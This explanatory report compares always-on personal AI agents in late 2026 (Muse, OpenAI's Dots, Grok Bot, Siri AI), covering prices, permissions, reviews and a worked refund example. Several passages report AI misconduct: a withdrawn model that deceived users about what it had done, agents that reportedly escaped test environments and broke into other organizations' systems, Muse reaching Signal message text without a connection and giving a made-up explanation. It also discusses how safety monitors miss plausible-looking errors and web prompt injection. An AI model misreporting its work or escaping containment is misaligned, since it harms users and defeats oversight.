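In *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Moore (2026) complains that people who don't do real work designed Muse, and that it "wants to take the life out of your life". A more specific form of this criticism is that many of the tasks Meta chose to showcase do not need an agent. One way to test this is to take tasks that Meta or Muse's users have described and identify the simplest kind of system that could do each.

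| Task | Simplest system that would do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make a grocery list from a saved recipe video | Chatbot, if it can see the video | The result is a list |
| Suggest a menu for a dinner party | Chatbot | The result is a suggestion |
| Buy cinema tickets | Assistant | The user knows what they want, and it takes one action |
| Book a ski weekend | Agent | Travel, rooms and dates have to fit together, and then the job ends |
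| Cancel forgotten subscriptions | Agent | It has to find them and deal with each company |
| Negotiate a lower internet bill | Agent | The next step depends on the provider's reply |
| Sell a car for a good price | Always-on agent | Offers arrive over days or weeks |
| Adjust a training plan as the user's life changes | Always-on agent | There is no end point, and the changes arrive unannounced |

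The criticism is right about the first three tasks. Siri AI could probably handle the menu, and the list if it had the text of the recipe. It could also buy the tickets if the cinema's app declared the right action. But the criticism is wrong about the rest, because a chatbot can explain how to cancel a subscription, but the user would still have to do the tedious work of finding the right page, signing in and refusing special offers.

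The critics have a stronger argument when they consider how often each task comes up. A household needs a grocery list every week but may sell a car only once in several years. The jobs that most need an always-on agent are often rare, and months could pass without one. Meta would answer that one agent should handle the simple jobs together. A chatbot can write the list, but Muse can also order the food and, if the shop is out of something, ask about a substitute before the guests arrive.

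## Dots: OpenAI's agents in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026, at DevDay, its yearly developer conference. Grok Bot had launched seven weeks earlier, and Muse three weeks earlier. A dot is an always-on agent inside ChatGPT, where it appears as a single long conversation just below the "New chat" button. The user names it and chooses how it looks, from a plain colored ring to a hexagon in a beret.

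Muse was free, but a dot came only with ChatGPT's more expensive plans. According to *OpenAI connects the Dots* (Newton, 2026), Sam Altman told reporters that day to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". Nine weeks later, the cheapest plan with a dot cost $20 a month, down from $100.

### Plans and prices

In September, individuals needed ChatGPT Pro to get a dot. ClawBeat's *Full Guide to OpenAI dots* (2026) lists three Pro tiers, at $100, $200 and $500 a month, and OpenAI introduced the $500 tier at the same event. Businesses could get dots on the Business Premium and Enterprise plans. Keverenge reported that OpenAI released Dots gradually and only in some countries, so not all paying customers got one at once.

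| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| September 29 | Launch for Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise |
| November 13 | Pro subscribers in the United States could have a dot pay for purchases |
| By November 20 | OpenAI was testing Dots with some Plus subscribers |
| December 2 | Plus and Business Standard joined the list; Dots opened in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland; dots could sign in to websites with saved passwords |

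*OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reported the November test, which lasted only a couple of weeks before OpenAI gave Dots to every Plus subscriber at no extra charge. Plus subscribers in the European Union could therefore have a dot five days before Muse arrived there. OpenAI now turns dots on by default on the Enterprise plan.

The subscription price may not reflect what a dot costs to run. In early October, OpenAI was not yet counting a dot's work against the subscriber's usage allowance, according to *OpenAI’s Dots*, John Voorhees's (2026) MacStories account of his first days with one. Voorhees left DevDay with the impression that OpenAI was being cautious to avoid running out of servers. That is plausible. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so giving a dot to one in a hundred would mean 12 million agents, each with its own cloud computer.

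### How a dot works

At launch, every dot ran on GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released. Each dot has a Linux cloud computer with a browser, and the user can open the computer at any time to see what the dot is doing, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). OpenAI's plugins connect dots to more than 4,000 apps.

A new dot can use only its own machine. It asks for access to the user's mail or files when a task requires them, so the user grants permissions task by task instead of all at the start.

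With permission, a dot can also work on the user's own computer, but this is more awkward. The ChatGPT app has to be open on that computer, and a dot can connect to only one Mac at a time. Voorhees keeps scripts on two Mac minis and works on other Macs. To switch his dot to one of the minis from a coffee shop, he first had to connect to the mini remotely and grant permission on it. Bad Wi-Fi can make that impossible. Files that exist only on a Mac may also be out of reach at night, when the Mac is asleep.

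The user can type to the dot or call it. It has one memory across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, and it learns the user's preferences from feedback. Because the memory is shared, the dot answering colleagues in Slack may also have information from the user's private calendar. A user who wants to keep work and home apart might prefer Grok Bot's separate memories.

OpenAI argues for a single dot on the grounds that GPT-6 Astra is good enough at everything to make specialists unnecessary. Voorhees replies that skill is only one reason to want several. He would like to follow two large projects without mixing up their messages, or to keep personal jobs separate from work. His one conversation soon became long, and ChatGPT's search did not cover it. He moved big jobs into separate Codex threads for the dot to manage, and this workaround was reliable. OpenAI says it will let users have several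 dots, as Bonifacic (2026) reported at launch in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

OpenAI also previewed specialist dots for companies. Unlike an ordinary dot, which acts for one person using that person's accounts, a specialist dot has its own identity and login. The company sets it up for one defined job, such as procurement or processing invoices. OpenAI is starting with small pilots in which its engineers help define what each agent is responsible for.

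### From a forgotten invoice to a sent one

Riley reports that one early tester outside OpenAI had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Suppose a writer like him gave his dot a standing goal: "Make sure I get paid for everything I write." The sequence below follows OpenAI's account of how dots work, but the details are invented.

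1. The dot asks for access to the writer's mailbox and to the folder of past invoices, and the writer agrees.
2. Two weeks later, with no task in hand, the dot looks through the connected apps for ways to help. OpenAI calls this proactive research, and it is read-only.
3. It finds an email in which an editor accepts an article for $600, and no invoice to match.
4. On its own computer, it fills in an invoice modeled on the earlier ones and drafts a short email to the editor.
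5. It sends the writer a message saying what it found and asking whether to send the invoice.
6. The writer remembers that the editor later agreed to $650, corrects the amount and approves.
7. The email uses the writer's account and shares information with someone else, so it has to clear a check called auto-review before it goes.
8. The dot sends the invoice and keeps the goal. If no payment has arrived after 30 days, it can draft a reminder.

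The third step sets this apart from a scheduled task or an automation. A forgotten invoice produces no event, such as an incoming email, that could start the software. To find it, the dot has to compare what the writer delivered with what the writer billed, without anything prompting it to. A dot that ran only when new messages arrived would miss the invoice unless the editor wrote to ask for it.

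At OpenAI, dots start investigating a bug as soon as someone reports it in the company's Slack. They also turn new designs into working apps while staff focus on customer feedback.

### What a dot may do alone

Users set their own approval rules, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls Custom Rules. A user might let the dot accept meetings by itself but require it to ask before declining one. For every dot, Auto-review also checks any action that could affect the user's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the dot if it detects a safety problem.

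Muse has a similar separate check called Sentinel, and SpaceXAI's has nearly the same name, Auto Review. Such a check is best at catching actions that look wrong, like sending a whole folder of tax records to a stranger. An invoice sent to the right editor for $600 instead of $650 looks normal, and only the writer is in a position to catch the mistake. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

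The read-only limit is a simpler safeguard. If a dot misunderstands something during its unprompted research, it will probably just make a useless suggestion. The limit applies only to what the dot does on its own initiative, so a user who assigns a job and approves its steps relies on the other safeguards.

Since December 2, a dot has been able to log in to websites with passwords the user has saved in ChatGPT's password manager or in 1Password. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide from a security site, the dot asks to sign in, the user checks the website's address and approves, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says that with 1Password, the model never sees the password.

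The user therefore approves the login once, and the approval may cover many later visits. Someone who lets a dot into a shop's website to look up one order may not realize that the dot can still open the account days later. Xcelcor advises users to check which websites their dot may open, which password manager they have connected, what the dot remembers and whether OpenAI trains its models on the dot's work. OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

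By contrast, the user must approve each purchase. Purchases go through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI released it to Pro subscribers in the United States on November 13 and to Plus subscribers there in December. The dot can find the goods and prepare the order, but the user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and approves with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). The shop receives a payment token instead of the card number, and the dot never has the card's details.

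OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the Wallet as the first to combine hidden card details with a security check on every purchase. The combination may be new, although Muse could already pay with single-use card numbers. The Wallet is safer than Grok Bot's saved cards, which a Bot can read.

Requiring approval also makes purchases slower. If concert tickets go on sale while the user is in a meeting, the dot can prepare the order but cannot buy the tickets until the user checks their phone and approves it. OpenAI expects to let users delegate purchases over time. Shops can also block agents from their websites, as Amazon did with Muse, so OpenAI published tools and guidance to help businesses tell legitimate agents from fraudulent ones.

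### The model OpenAI withdrew the day before

On September 28, the day before DevDay, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to Newton's summary, one reason was that the model regularly "deceived users about what it had and had not done". The model did not go into Dots, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes it as delayed, not scrapped.

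This fault would be a nuisance in a chatbot and much worse in an always-on agent. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a paragraph can see at once whether it has. The writer who approved an invoice from a phone has only the dot's report that it was sent. If that report were false, the writer might not find out until the payment was a month late, and might then blame the editor.

Auto-review would probably not help either, because it checks actions before they happen, and here no action takes place. The writer would have to check something other than the dot's own report, such as the mailbox's sent folder. ChatGPT also lists the dot's recent activity, and the user can open the cloud computer. But checking every report this way would use up much of the time the dot was supposed to save.

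At DevDay, Altman and other executives stressed that Dots would use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned than the model it had dropped. "Aligned" here means doing what users and developers intend, which includes reporting its work truthfully. OpenAI's safety post puts the choice of model first among the protections, under the heading "A model built to understand what you mean".

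The reassurance has some value, but it compares GPT-6 Astra with a model that OpenAI judged unfit to release, which is a low standard. The cancellation is better evidence. OpenAI gave up a new model the day before its biggest event of the year, so it was evidently testing for this kind of fault and was prepared to act on what it found. That makes it less likely, though still possible, that GPT-6 Astra has the same fault to the same degree.

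OpenAI had other reasons to reassure people. In *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*, Wright (2026) recalls months of reports that the company's agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Wright thinks OpenAI gave dots their cuddly looks to counter that reputation. That may well be true, but users can't judge how safe a dot is from its looks.

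Some coverage confuses the withdrawn model with GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI introduced at DevDay. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026) refers to a "GPT-6.1 Astra announcement" but links those words to OpenAI's page about GPT-6.1 Sol. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had released the model it had just scrapped, or that dots ran on it.

### Newton's two hours

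Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, got access on launch day and used his dot for a couple of hours while writing his column. The dot, which he named Kicker, turned down a radio show invitation that had a scheduling conflict, drafted an email to his lawyer about a new vacation policy, and answered questions from his bookkeeper.

The hardest job was filling out a form from Newton's insurance broker about his company's new office. It included questions he could not answer offhand, such as the number of floors and whether there were fire sprinklers. The dot found the lease, searched city websites, looked in the company's budget documents and asked Newton several questions. It could then answer all but two of the broker's questions.

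The answers weren't all in one document, so the dot had to work out where each might be and recognize when it needed to ask. It's also a good sign that the dot left two questions open, since a guess about sprinklers could cause trouble with a later claim. A chatbot might have answered some of the questions from the lease, but Newton would have had to find the lease first.

When he asked what else they should do, the dot used the transcript of a team meeting to write an agenda for the next one and prepared notes for a panel he was due to moderate. With his permission, it also wrote to his speaking agent about a possible scheduling conflict in November.

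Newton called Dots the most impressive agent he had tried so far, but stressed that he had tested it very little. He also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which would, if anything, bias him against Dots. The larger limitation is his two-hour test, which is too short for an always-on agent. He assigned nearly all the jobs himself and was at his desk throughout, and the dot offered its own ideas only when he asked. ChatGPT Work could have done much of this.

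He was glad to pay $100 a month because he expects Meta to fill Muse with suggested purchases to earn commissions, and he doesn't want to sort through them whenever he checks on a project. That is reasonable for someone starting a company, but few people who want help with a phone bill would pay $1,200 a year to avoid suggested purchases.

### Shipper's conflict and his lost messages

Dan Shipper, who reviewed Dots in *Vibe Check* (2026) for the technology publication Every, had used a version of it for several days before the launch. His dot, Boo, sorted requests from Slack and email so that he could deal with them without opening his inbox. Once, when he was moving a flight, Boo warned him that the new time would clash with a meeting someone had proposed in a Slack message he had not yet read.

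This is the best example from the first reviews of what an always-on agent adds. Shipper could not have asked about the clash, because he did not know about the meeting. The dot must have already read the message, kept it in memory and connected it with the flight change. An assistant that only responds to requests would have moved the flight and left him to discover the clash later.

Even so, he found Dots too buggy to recommend. He had frequent trouble with permissions, some messages went missing, and the dot often failed to connect to the browser inside the ChatGPT app. He and the dot were also confused about whether it should be working on its own cloud computer, in the browser in his main conversation, or in a separate ChatGPT thread it had started and was managing.

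The missing messages are the most serious of these faults. An always-on agent is supposed to be silent for long periods, so a user whose instruction never arrived will tend to assume that the work is under way.

He also noticed that a dot edits a document in Google Docs very slowly, because it has to work through a browser page that Google designed for people. The delay disappears in OpenAI's own document editor. Siri AI's App Intents have the same speed advantage over a browser. An agent that works through the browser can use any website but is slower, which matters little at night and a good deal when someone is watching.

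Dots had become the main way Shipper used ChatGPT, but he told readers to wait a week or two for OpenAI to fix the bugs. He thought people already settled with Grok Bot or Muse had little reason to switch unless they also relied on ChatGPT or Codex.

### Later accounts

Voorhees wrote a few days later about the version OpenAI had released. Permissions were one of the things he liked best, because his dot asked for access at natural moments and let him get comfortable with each step before the next. Shipper's trouble with permissions may have come from bugs in the earlier version, or the two men may have given their dots different work. Voorhees was using his dot more and more, though he still found rough edges, mainly the limit of one dot and one Mac and the lack of search. OpenAI had either chosen these limits or not yet removed them.

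By late October, one complaint was that Dots had become too smooth. Karo (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners*, writes that they make agents feel easy for first-time users but hide their reasoning, which can keep those users from learning. The user can watch the cloud computer and see which page a dot has opened, but not why it chose that page. This may be a fair trade for a beginner, but it becomes a problem when the dot makes a poor choice, because the user can correct only the result.

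In *ChatGPT Dots*, Rob Hoeijmakers (2026) describes trying a dot in his business in the week of the December expansion. He had read OpenAI's email several times without seeing what was new, since he already had AI connected to his documents, mail and calendar and could automate recurring tasks. After a few days he began to see a difference. He starts each conversation in his other tools and decides when to come back to it, while a dot takes on a responsibility. His first reaction fits the statement by OpenAI's Alexander Embiricos that most of the technology is not new.

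M.G. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, had looked forward to the launch but came away "sort of confused". He saw a conflict between Altman's promise of a new way to work and the product's fuzzy characters, which seemed to belong to something more playful. Newton, who watched the same event, thought Dots was more focused on business than Muse.

OpenAI has since moved toward household uses. Its December announcement covers everyday life before work. A dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or spot a clash in a volunteer event's schedule and help rearrange the shifts. Meta advertises similar jobs for Muse. OpenAI is also still developing two workplace features that Grok Bot already had. It plans to give dots their own email addresses and is working on help during live meetings, according to Keverenge (2026), *OpenAI brings its always-on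 Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

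## One refund request in four products

In OpenAI's December example, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. SpaceXAI also lists refund claims among the jobs for a Bot, people have used Muse for product returns, and Siri AI can do parts of this work when asked.

In this invented example, a user buys the television online for $1,500 on November 14, and the shop emails a receipt. On December 3 the shop cuts the price to $1,200. Its policy gives customers 30 days from purchase to claim the difference through an online form that requires the order number, so the user has until December 14 to claim $300.

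Getting the refund takes six steps: learning of the purchase, noticing the lower price, reading the policy, filling in the form, getting the user's consent, and checking a week later whether the money has arrived. A step counts as documented if the company has described the necessary function in help pages, release notes or a technical account. It counts as observed if someone outside the company has reported the product doing it, or something close to it. Any other step is unknown. OpenAI's sentence about the television isn't enough by itself to count for any step, because OpenAI promises a result there without describing how a dot achieves it. No reviewer appears to have followed such a refund from start to finish in any of the four products.

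### Finding the receipt and noticing the price

All four companies document the first step, which is searching the user's mail. The user has to connect a mailbox to Muse, Dots or Grok Bot, whereas Siri AI can already search the mail on the iPhone. In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, Radochia (2026) had Muse and Dots go through his email, and Muse caught several things he had overlooked.

The second step is much harder, and there are two versions of it. *ChatGPT Plus Dots in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) describes the easier one, in which the user asks a dot to watch for a price drop on something they have bought. The dot then has a standing goal and knows which product to follow. In OpenAI's version, the dot would have to start checking the television's price without being asked, and presumably the prices of other purchases too. For someone who bought 20 things last month, a daily check would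 mean about 600 page visits a month, most of them useless. A dot could avoid this by waiting for the shop to email about a sale and comparing the email with the receipt, but OpenAI has not said which method it uses.

The easier version requires a stored goal, a schedule and a browser, which the companies document for the three always-on agents. Radochia observed a similar task in Muse and Dots, which both searched eBay for old computer equipment several times a day. He told Muse to sort by newest and show only fixed-price items, and he could set how often it messaged him. An agent following one television would use the same features. The closest observation for Grok Bot is the second-hand report of a Bot that checked an X account every 30 minutes.

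It is unknown whether any of the three would notice the lower price without being asked. Meta advertises that Muse "proactively helps people meet their goals", and SpaceXAI's product page describes Bots starting work before anyone asks, but neither claim shows that the agent would compare today's price with an old receipt. OpenAI documents that dots do read-only research unprompted, which makes its example plausible.

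Siri AI would not detect the price drop. Apple documents a partial substitute, Notify Me in Safari, but the user would have to set it up for a television they already own, and few people keep checking the price of something they have bought.

### The policy and the form

A price-match policy is normally a public web page. According to the companies' documentation, Muse, Dots and Grok Bot can open it in their own browsers, and Siri AI can look it up or read it when it is on the user's screen. The closest observed example is Casey Newton's dot, which read a lease and searched city websites to answer an insurance broker's questions.

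Opening the policy page is easier than applying the policy correctly. A shop might count the 30 days from delivery, exclude clearance sales or refuse to match prices from other sellers on its own site. If an agent wrongly treats the purchase as eligible, the shop will reject the claim, wasting a few minutes. If it wrongly treats the purchase as ineligible, it may never mention the lower price, and the user loses $300 without finding out. No published test shows how often any of the products makes either mistake.

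To fill in the form, an agent usually has to sign in to the shop's website. Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all document ways to do this with saved passwords. Newton's dot came close to this step when it worked through the broker's form, and Muse users have posted about successful returns. When Radochia was planning a drive to Florida, Muse took him to the reservation pages of the hotels he wanted, but he didn't yet trust it to complete the bookings. No outside report shows Grok Bot filling in a refund form.

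The shop can still block an agent. If the user had bought the television from Amazon, which blocks Muse, the agent might find the receipt in the mailbox but be unable to check the price or send the form.

Apple documents no way for Siri AI to fill in the form on the website. It does say Siri AI can draft text, so if the shop accepts claims by email, Siri AI could write one with the order number and the two prices. The shop's app might also offer a refund action through App Intents, but custom actions in third-party apps won't reach customers before spring 2027. None of Apple's examples is a refund, and it is unknown whether any shop will offer Siri a refund action.

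### Consent and the following week

According to OpenAI's documentation, a dot's actions must pass a separate check if they share information or could affect the user's accounts, and users can set their own approval rules. One early tester saw his dot wait for approval before sending an invoice. The approval request can arrive as a text message. OpenAI says dots began texting Pro subscribers in the United States on October 28, through iMessage or RCS, the newer standard for texts between phones. Quintet notes that Plus subscribers still can't get these texts, so they have to check the ChatGPT app for requests.

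According to Meta's documentation, Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. Submitting a refund form is neither, but the form contains personal data, and Muse's separate safety program checks whether the user has permitted that data to leave the cloud computer. Muse should therefore ask before submitting the form, unless the user has already given permission that covers the shop.

Grok Bot users can require approval before a Bot submits anything. But under SpaceXAI's rules, approval requests from unattended work expire after 30 minutes, so a request sent when a Bot found the lower price at 3 a.m. would expire before breakfast. With 11 days left to claim, the expiry would do no harm if the Bot asked again the next day, but it is unknown whether it would.

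Siri AI acts only when asked, so the user has usually consented by making the request. A refund in a shop's app might need a second confirmation, and it is unknown how Siri AI would handle that.

Suppose the user approves and the agent sends the form on December 3. On December 10 it should check whether the shop has paid. The companies document a feature for this kind of follow-up in all three always-on agents: scheduled jobs in Muse, routines in Grok Bot, and work between conversations in Dots. According to Quintet, a dot's profile now also shows what it is watching in the background, so the user can check that it is still tracking the refund. Radochia received useful reminders from Muse about upcoming events, which is a similar task, but nobody has reported an agent chasing a late refund after a week.

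An agent would also need the card statement to confirm that the refund has arrived, because an email saying "We have issued your refund" doesn't prove that $300 has reached the user's card. ChatGPT users in the United States can connect their financial accounts, but it is unclear whether a dot can use that connection to check for the refund.

Siri AI has no documented way to return to the job. The user can ask it for a reminder on December 10 and then ask it to look for an email from the shop.

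### The products side by side

| | Siri AI | Muse | Dots | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the work | The user's request | A request, a schedule or a change Muse is watching for | A request, a schedule, an event in an app, or the dot's own read-only research | A request, a schedule, an event or another Bot |
| Where it runs | The device, and servers that keep nothing afterward | A cloud computer | A cloud computer, or the user's own with permission | One cloud computer for all the user's Bots |
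| What it can reach | Mail, messages, photos, the screen, the web and actions that apps declare | Connected accounts, and websites that allow it | Connected accounts, and websites that allow it | Connected accounts, and websites that allow it |
| When it asks | Unclear for actions in other companies' apps | Before sensitive actions not already permitted | According to the user's rules, and before every purchase | According to the user's rules and the risk |
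| Price and availability in December 2026 | Free on supported devices; not on iPhones in the EU or in mainland China | Free up to a limit; United States, Canada and the EU | From $20 a month; not on ChatGPT's Free or Go plans | From $30 a month for new customers |

The refund would pay for 15 months of the cheapest plan that includes a dot, or ten months of Grok Bot. In November it would have covered only three months of Dots. Someone who gets one such refund a year would end the year $60 ahead with Dots and $60 behind with Grok Bot. This comparison slightly understates Grok Bot's value, because its subscription also includes the Grok chatbot, Cursor and X Premium, the paid version of the social network, according to SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) page.

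### What outside agents can reach on an iPhone

An outside agent can get much of an iPhone owner's data without access to the phone, because mail and calendars are usually also stored on a server that the agent can reach from its cloud computer. OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse can both access email, logins and calendar events, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). What a dot can do depends on which accounts and services the user lets it access (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

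On October 27, OpenAI added plugins that let ChatGPT search iCloud Mail and check and update iCloud calendar events. Dots use ChatGPT's plugins, so a dot can probably find the television receipt even if the user has only an iCloud mailbox. Siri AI's access to mail is therefore less of an advantage than it was at launch.

iOS does not let other companies' apps read conversations in Apple's Messages app, so if the shop had sent the order number by text, the user would have to copy it into the chat with the agent. A user can exchange texts with a dot, but OpenAI states that this gives neither the dot nor the company access to the user's other conversations.

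Other messaging apps have similar protection on the iPhone, though less on Android. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) summarizes tests that Reuters ran with help from staff of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and the AI Now Institute, a research organization. On an Android phone, Muse obtained the text of Signal messages although the user had not connected Signal to it. Muse had permission to read the notifications in which Android shows incoming messages, so it got the text without breaking the encryption. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

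Meta called the cases isolated and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Even if that is accurate, someone who lets Muse read notifications during setup may not realize that the permission covers private chats. The iPhone result is reassuring, but it applies to the setup Reuters tested, and a later version of iOS or Muse could behave differently.

The Mac has looser limits than the iPhone. In September, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had read his private messages on a Mac without permission, but Meta denied it. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) tried to reproduce the problem with his own Mac app. macOS blocked the app from reading the Messages database without a permission called Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the database through another app that had the permission, macOS showed a warning that Aten could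 hardly have missed. Reece concluded that Muse probably doesn't read the database without permission, though he couldn't establish what had happened on Aten's machine, and the explanation Muse gave was made up.

Reece did not test every route. According to Bot Mutiny, Reuters described another one on Macs that used accessibility features, which let software read the screen and operate apps for people with disabilities. Apple said it had since restricted this route and added permissions meant for agents. An iPhone owner whose messages also sync to a Mac could still give an agent Full Disk Access on the Mac, which would let it read conversations that it couldn't read on the iPhone.

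iOS also keeps outside agents from operating other apps. A dot cannot open the shop's app on the phone and press "Request refund", so it has to use the website. Most shops offer both, and the restriction matters mainly when a service exists only as an app or its website blocks agents.

### Where Siri AI could do better

Siri AI would have an advantage in handling the television refund if the information were only on the user's phone. For example, the user's partner might have bought the television and texted the order number, or the user might have bought it in a store and photographed the paper receipt. Siri AI can search messages and photos, while an outside agent would need the user to send it the text or the picture.

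Siri AI can also use what is on the screen. If the user sees the television listed for $1,200 in the shop's app, they could ask, "Is this the one I bought, and what did I pay?" Siri AI would need to recognize the model on the screen and match it with the receipt. Apple documents both abilities, though no reviewer has reported trying them together on this question. The user would get an answer without leaving the app or giving another company access to their mailbox.

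App actions could become a larger advantage. A shop that distrusts agents on its website might still offer Siri a refund action, because the shop would decide what Siri could do. But developers would have to add that action, and they have little reason to make refunds easier to claim. They have much more reason to add an action for placing orders.

The advantage is small for this job because online shops email receipts and publish their policies on the web, where all four products can find them. Siri AI's access to messages should matter more in tasks that involve friends and family, such as finding a date that six people have discussed in a group chat.

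### Tests of the products on the same tasks

Radochia's comparison comes closest to a head-to-head test. He gave his dot the jobs he had already given Muse and found that it handled the eBay searches and email just as well. The two agents planned different routes and hotels for the Florida trip, but both plans made sense to him. He considered the dot more versatile, chiefly because it had information about his projects in Codex and could manage them.

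He still decided to stay with Muse for the time being because it was free and easy to start, and he had never used more than half of his weekly allowance. His dot required a $100 subscription, which he admits "absolutely skews" his view. Less than three weeks after his article appeared, OpenAI made Dots available for $20, which greatly weakened the main reason for his choice. The article gives no scores or error counts, so it is useful as an account of one person's preference but of little help in ranking the agents.

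Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* also compares the two and concludes that they differ in abilities and purpose. It appeared on September 30, the day after OpenAI launched Dots, so no one could yet have seen how a dot in general release handled a job lasting weeks. No published test has run Siri AI or Grok Bot on the same tasks as the other products, and no measured ranking of the four exists.

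OpenAI tests this kind of work with *LifeVal*, a benchmark that measures how well AI helps people with everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. According to a Korean forum post, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), a model tries each of the 169 tasks several times, and its final score is the average over all tasks. At the highest effort listed, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3%, GPT-5.6 scored 80.0%, and GPT-6 Astra, the model that ran Dots at launch, scored 80.6%.

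OpenAI published scores only for its own models. It did not release the full list of tasks, the grading method or the test environment, so outsiders cannot run LifeVal on Muse or Siri AI. The scores are also a poor guide to how well a dot works in December, because Forlini reports that OpenAI now sends a dot's tasks to different models, some of them much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. LifeVal also measures how well a model does a task, but in the television refund example the product must first detect that there is a task.

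## What Apple is reported to be planning for 2027

Apple has not announced a Siri that keeps standing goals. Its chief executive has said publicly only that he wants agentic tools in Siri AI eventually. Nearly all the more specific information comes from Mark Gurman's newsletter of November 8, 2026, with a little from Apple's job listings.

### What Apple has said

John Ternus joined his first earnings call as chief executive on November 2, the date Apple's *Company News* gives for its fourth-quarter results. Snell's transcript, *One last time, this is Tim* (2026), shows that Ternus was also on the July 30 call as incoming chief executive, while Tim Cook was still in charge. Siri AI was one of the main topics of the November call, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Q4 2026 Earnings Call Takeaways* (2026).

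The next day, AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported that Ternus wanted Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once Apple could be sure users understood the risks. This is the firmest evidence of what Apple intends because it comes from Ternus, who makes the decision. The article appeared five days before Gurman's newsletter, so Apple's interest in agents was already public by then.

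The statement doesn't commit Apple to much, though. "Agentic" could describe an agent that books a trip and then stops, or one that watches prices for a year. Used loosely, it could even cover the app controls in iOS 27.3, which still run only on request. Apple will also judge for itself when users understand the risks, so the condition doesn't indicate a date.

### What Gurman was told and what he expects

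Gurman's newsletter contains an account of a meeting, a description of what Apple wants, and a forecast. They are not equally reliable.

The meeting is the most specific of these. According to Rechsteiner, Ternus told Craig Federighi, who runs software and AI, that Apple had to "accelerate" its software roadmap and move quickly beyond the essential improvements to Siri. Ternus was frustrated that Apple seemed to treat AI less urgently than its competitors did. Gurman must have heard this from someone who was there or had spoken to someone who was, so the wording may not be exact. The main point is easier to believe, since a new chief executive has good reason to ask for more speed when rivals have just released three agents.

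Gurman reports that Apple wants Siri to hold on to goals and work toward them, as Muse, Dots and Grok Bot do. His report is the evidence that Apple plans this particular product, since a demand for speed doesn't show what Apple has decided to build. MacDailyNews calls the plans "exploratory" and notes that Apple has confirmed no features or timeline. Apple could still drop the idea or release something much smaller.

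The 2027 date is a forecast. According to MacDailyNews, Gurman indicates that Apple "could begin shifting" Siri toward this approach as early as that year. Chawake (2026), in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*, writes that Apple could "deliver" an agentic Siri as early as next year. The Korean headline of 송 (2026), *애플 시리, 이르면 내년 스스로 목표 쫓는 AI 에이전트로 변신…CEO가 ‘가속’ 압박*, has Siri turning into an agent that pursues goals by itself, also as early as next year. Both versions omit "begin", and the headline also omits "could", so anyone who read only these would expect a finished product sooner than Gurman did.

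At least ten outlets, writing in five languages, had carried the story by November 10, but this coverage adds little to the evidence. Rechsteiner, MacDailyNews, 송 and Quintet all credit Gurman, and the others describe the same meeting or the same push to catch up. If Gurman's source was wrong about the meeting, most of these articles are wrong too. MobileSyrup's *Apple pushing to get more agentic Siri ASAP* (2026) presents the story as a race with Muse and Grok. *El CEO de Apple exigiría al jefe de software una estrategia* (Montoro, 2026) is more cautious, using the Spanish conditional "exigiría" to mark the claim as unconfirmed.

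Bloomberg's record on Siri is a reason to trust Gurman's reports of what happened at Apple more than his expectations for the product. Bloomberg's 2025 report that Cook had lost confidence in John Giannandrea fits what Apple did next. But the "always-on agent" Gurman described in May 2026 turned out in June to be an assistant that waits for requests. He may have described Apple's ambition correctly, and Apple may not have achieved it yet, but his description still didn't match what users would get.

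Prior (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, contrasts Ternus's private push with his measured public stance. The two are compatible, because Ternus can tell the public that Apple will wait until agents are safe enough and still press Federighi to shorten the wait. He may have a harder time persuading Federighi, who would be responsible for building the agent. The newsletter portrays Federighi as an AI skeptic who worries about privacy, security and the effects on society.

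### More time for iOS 28

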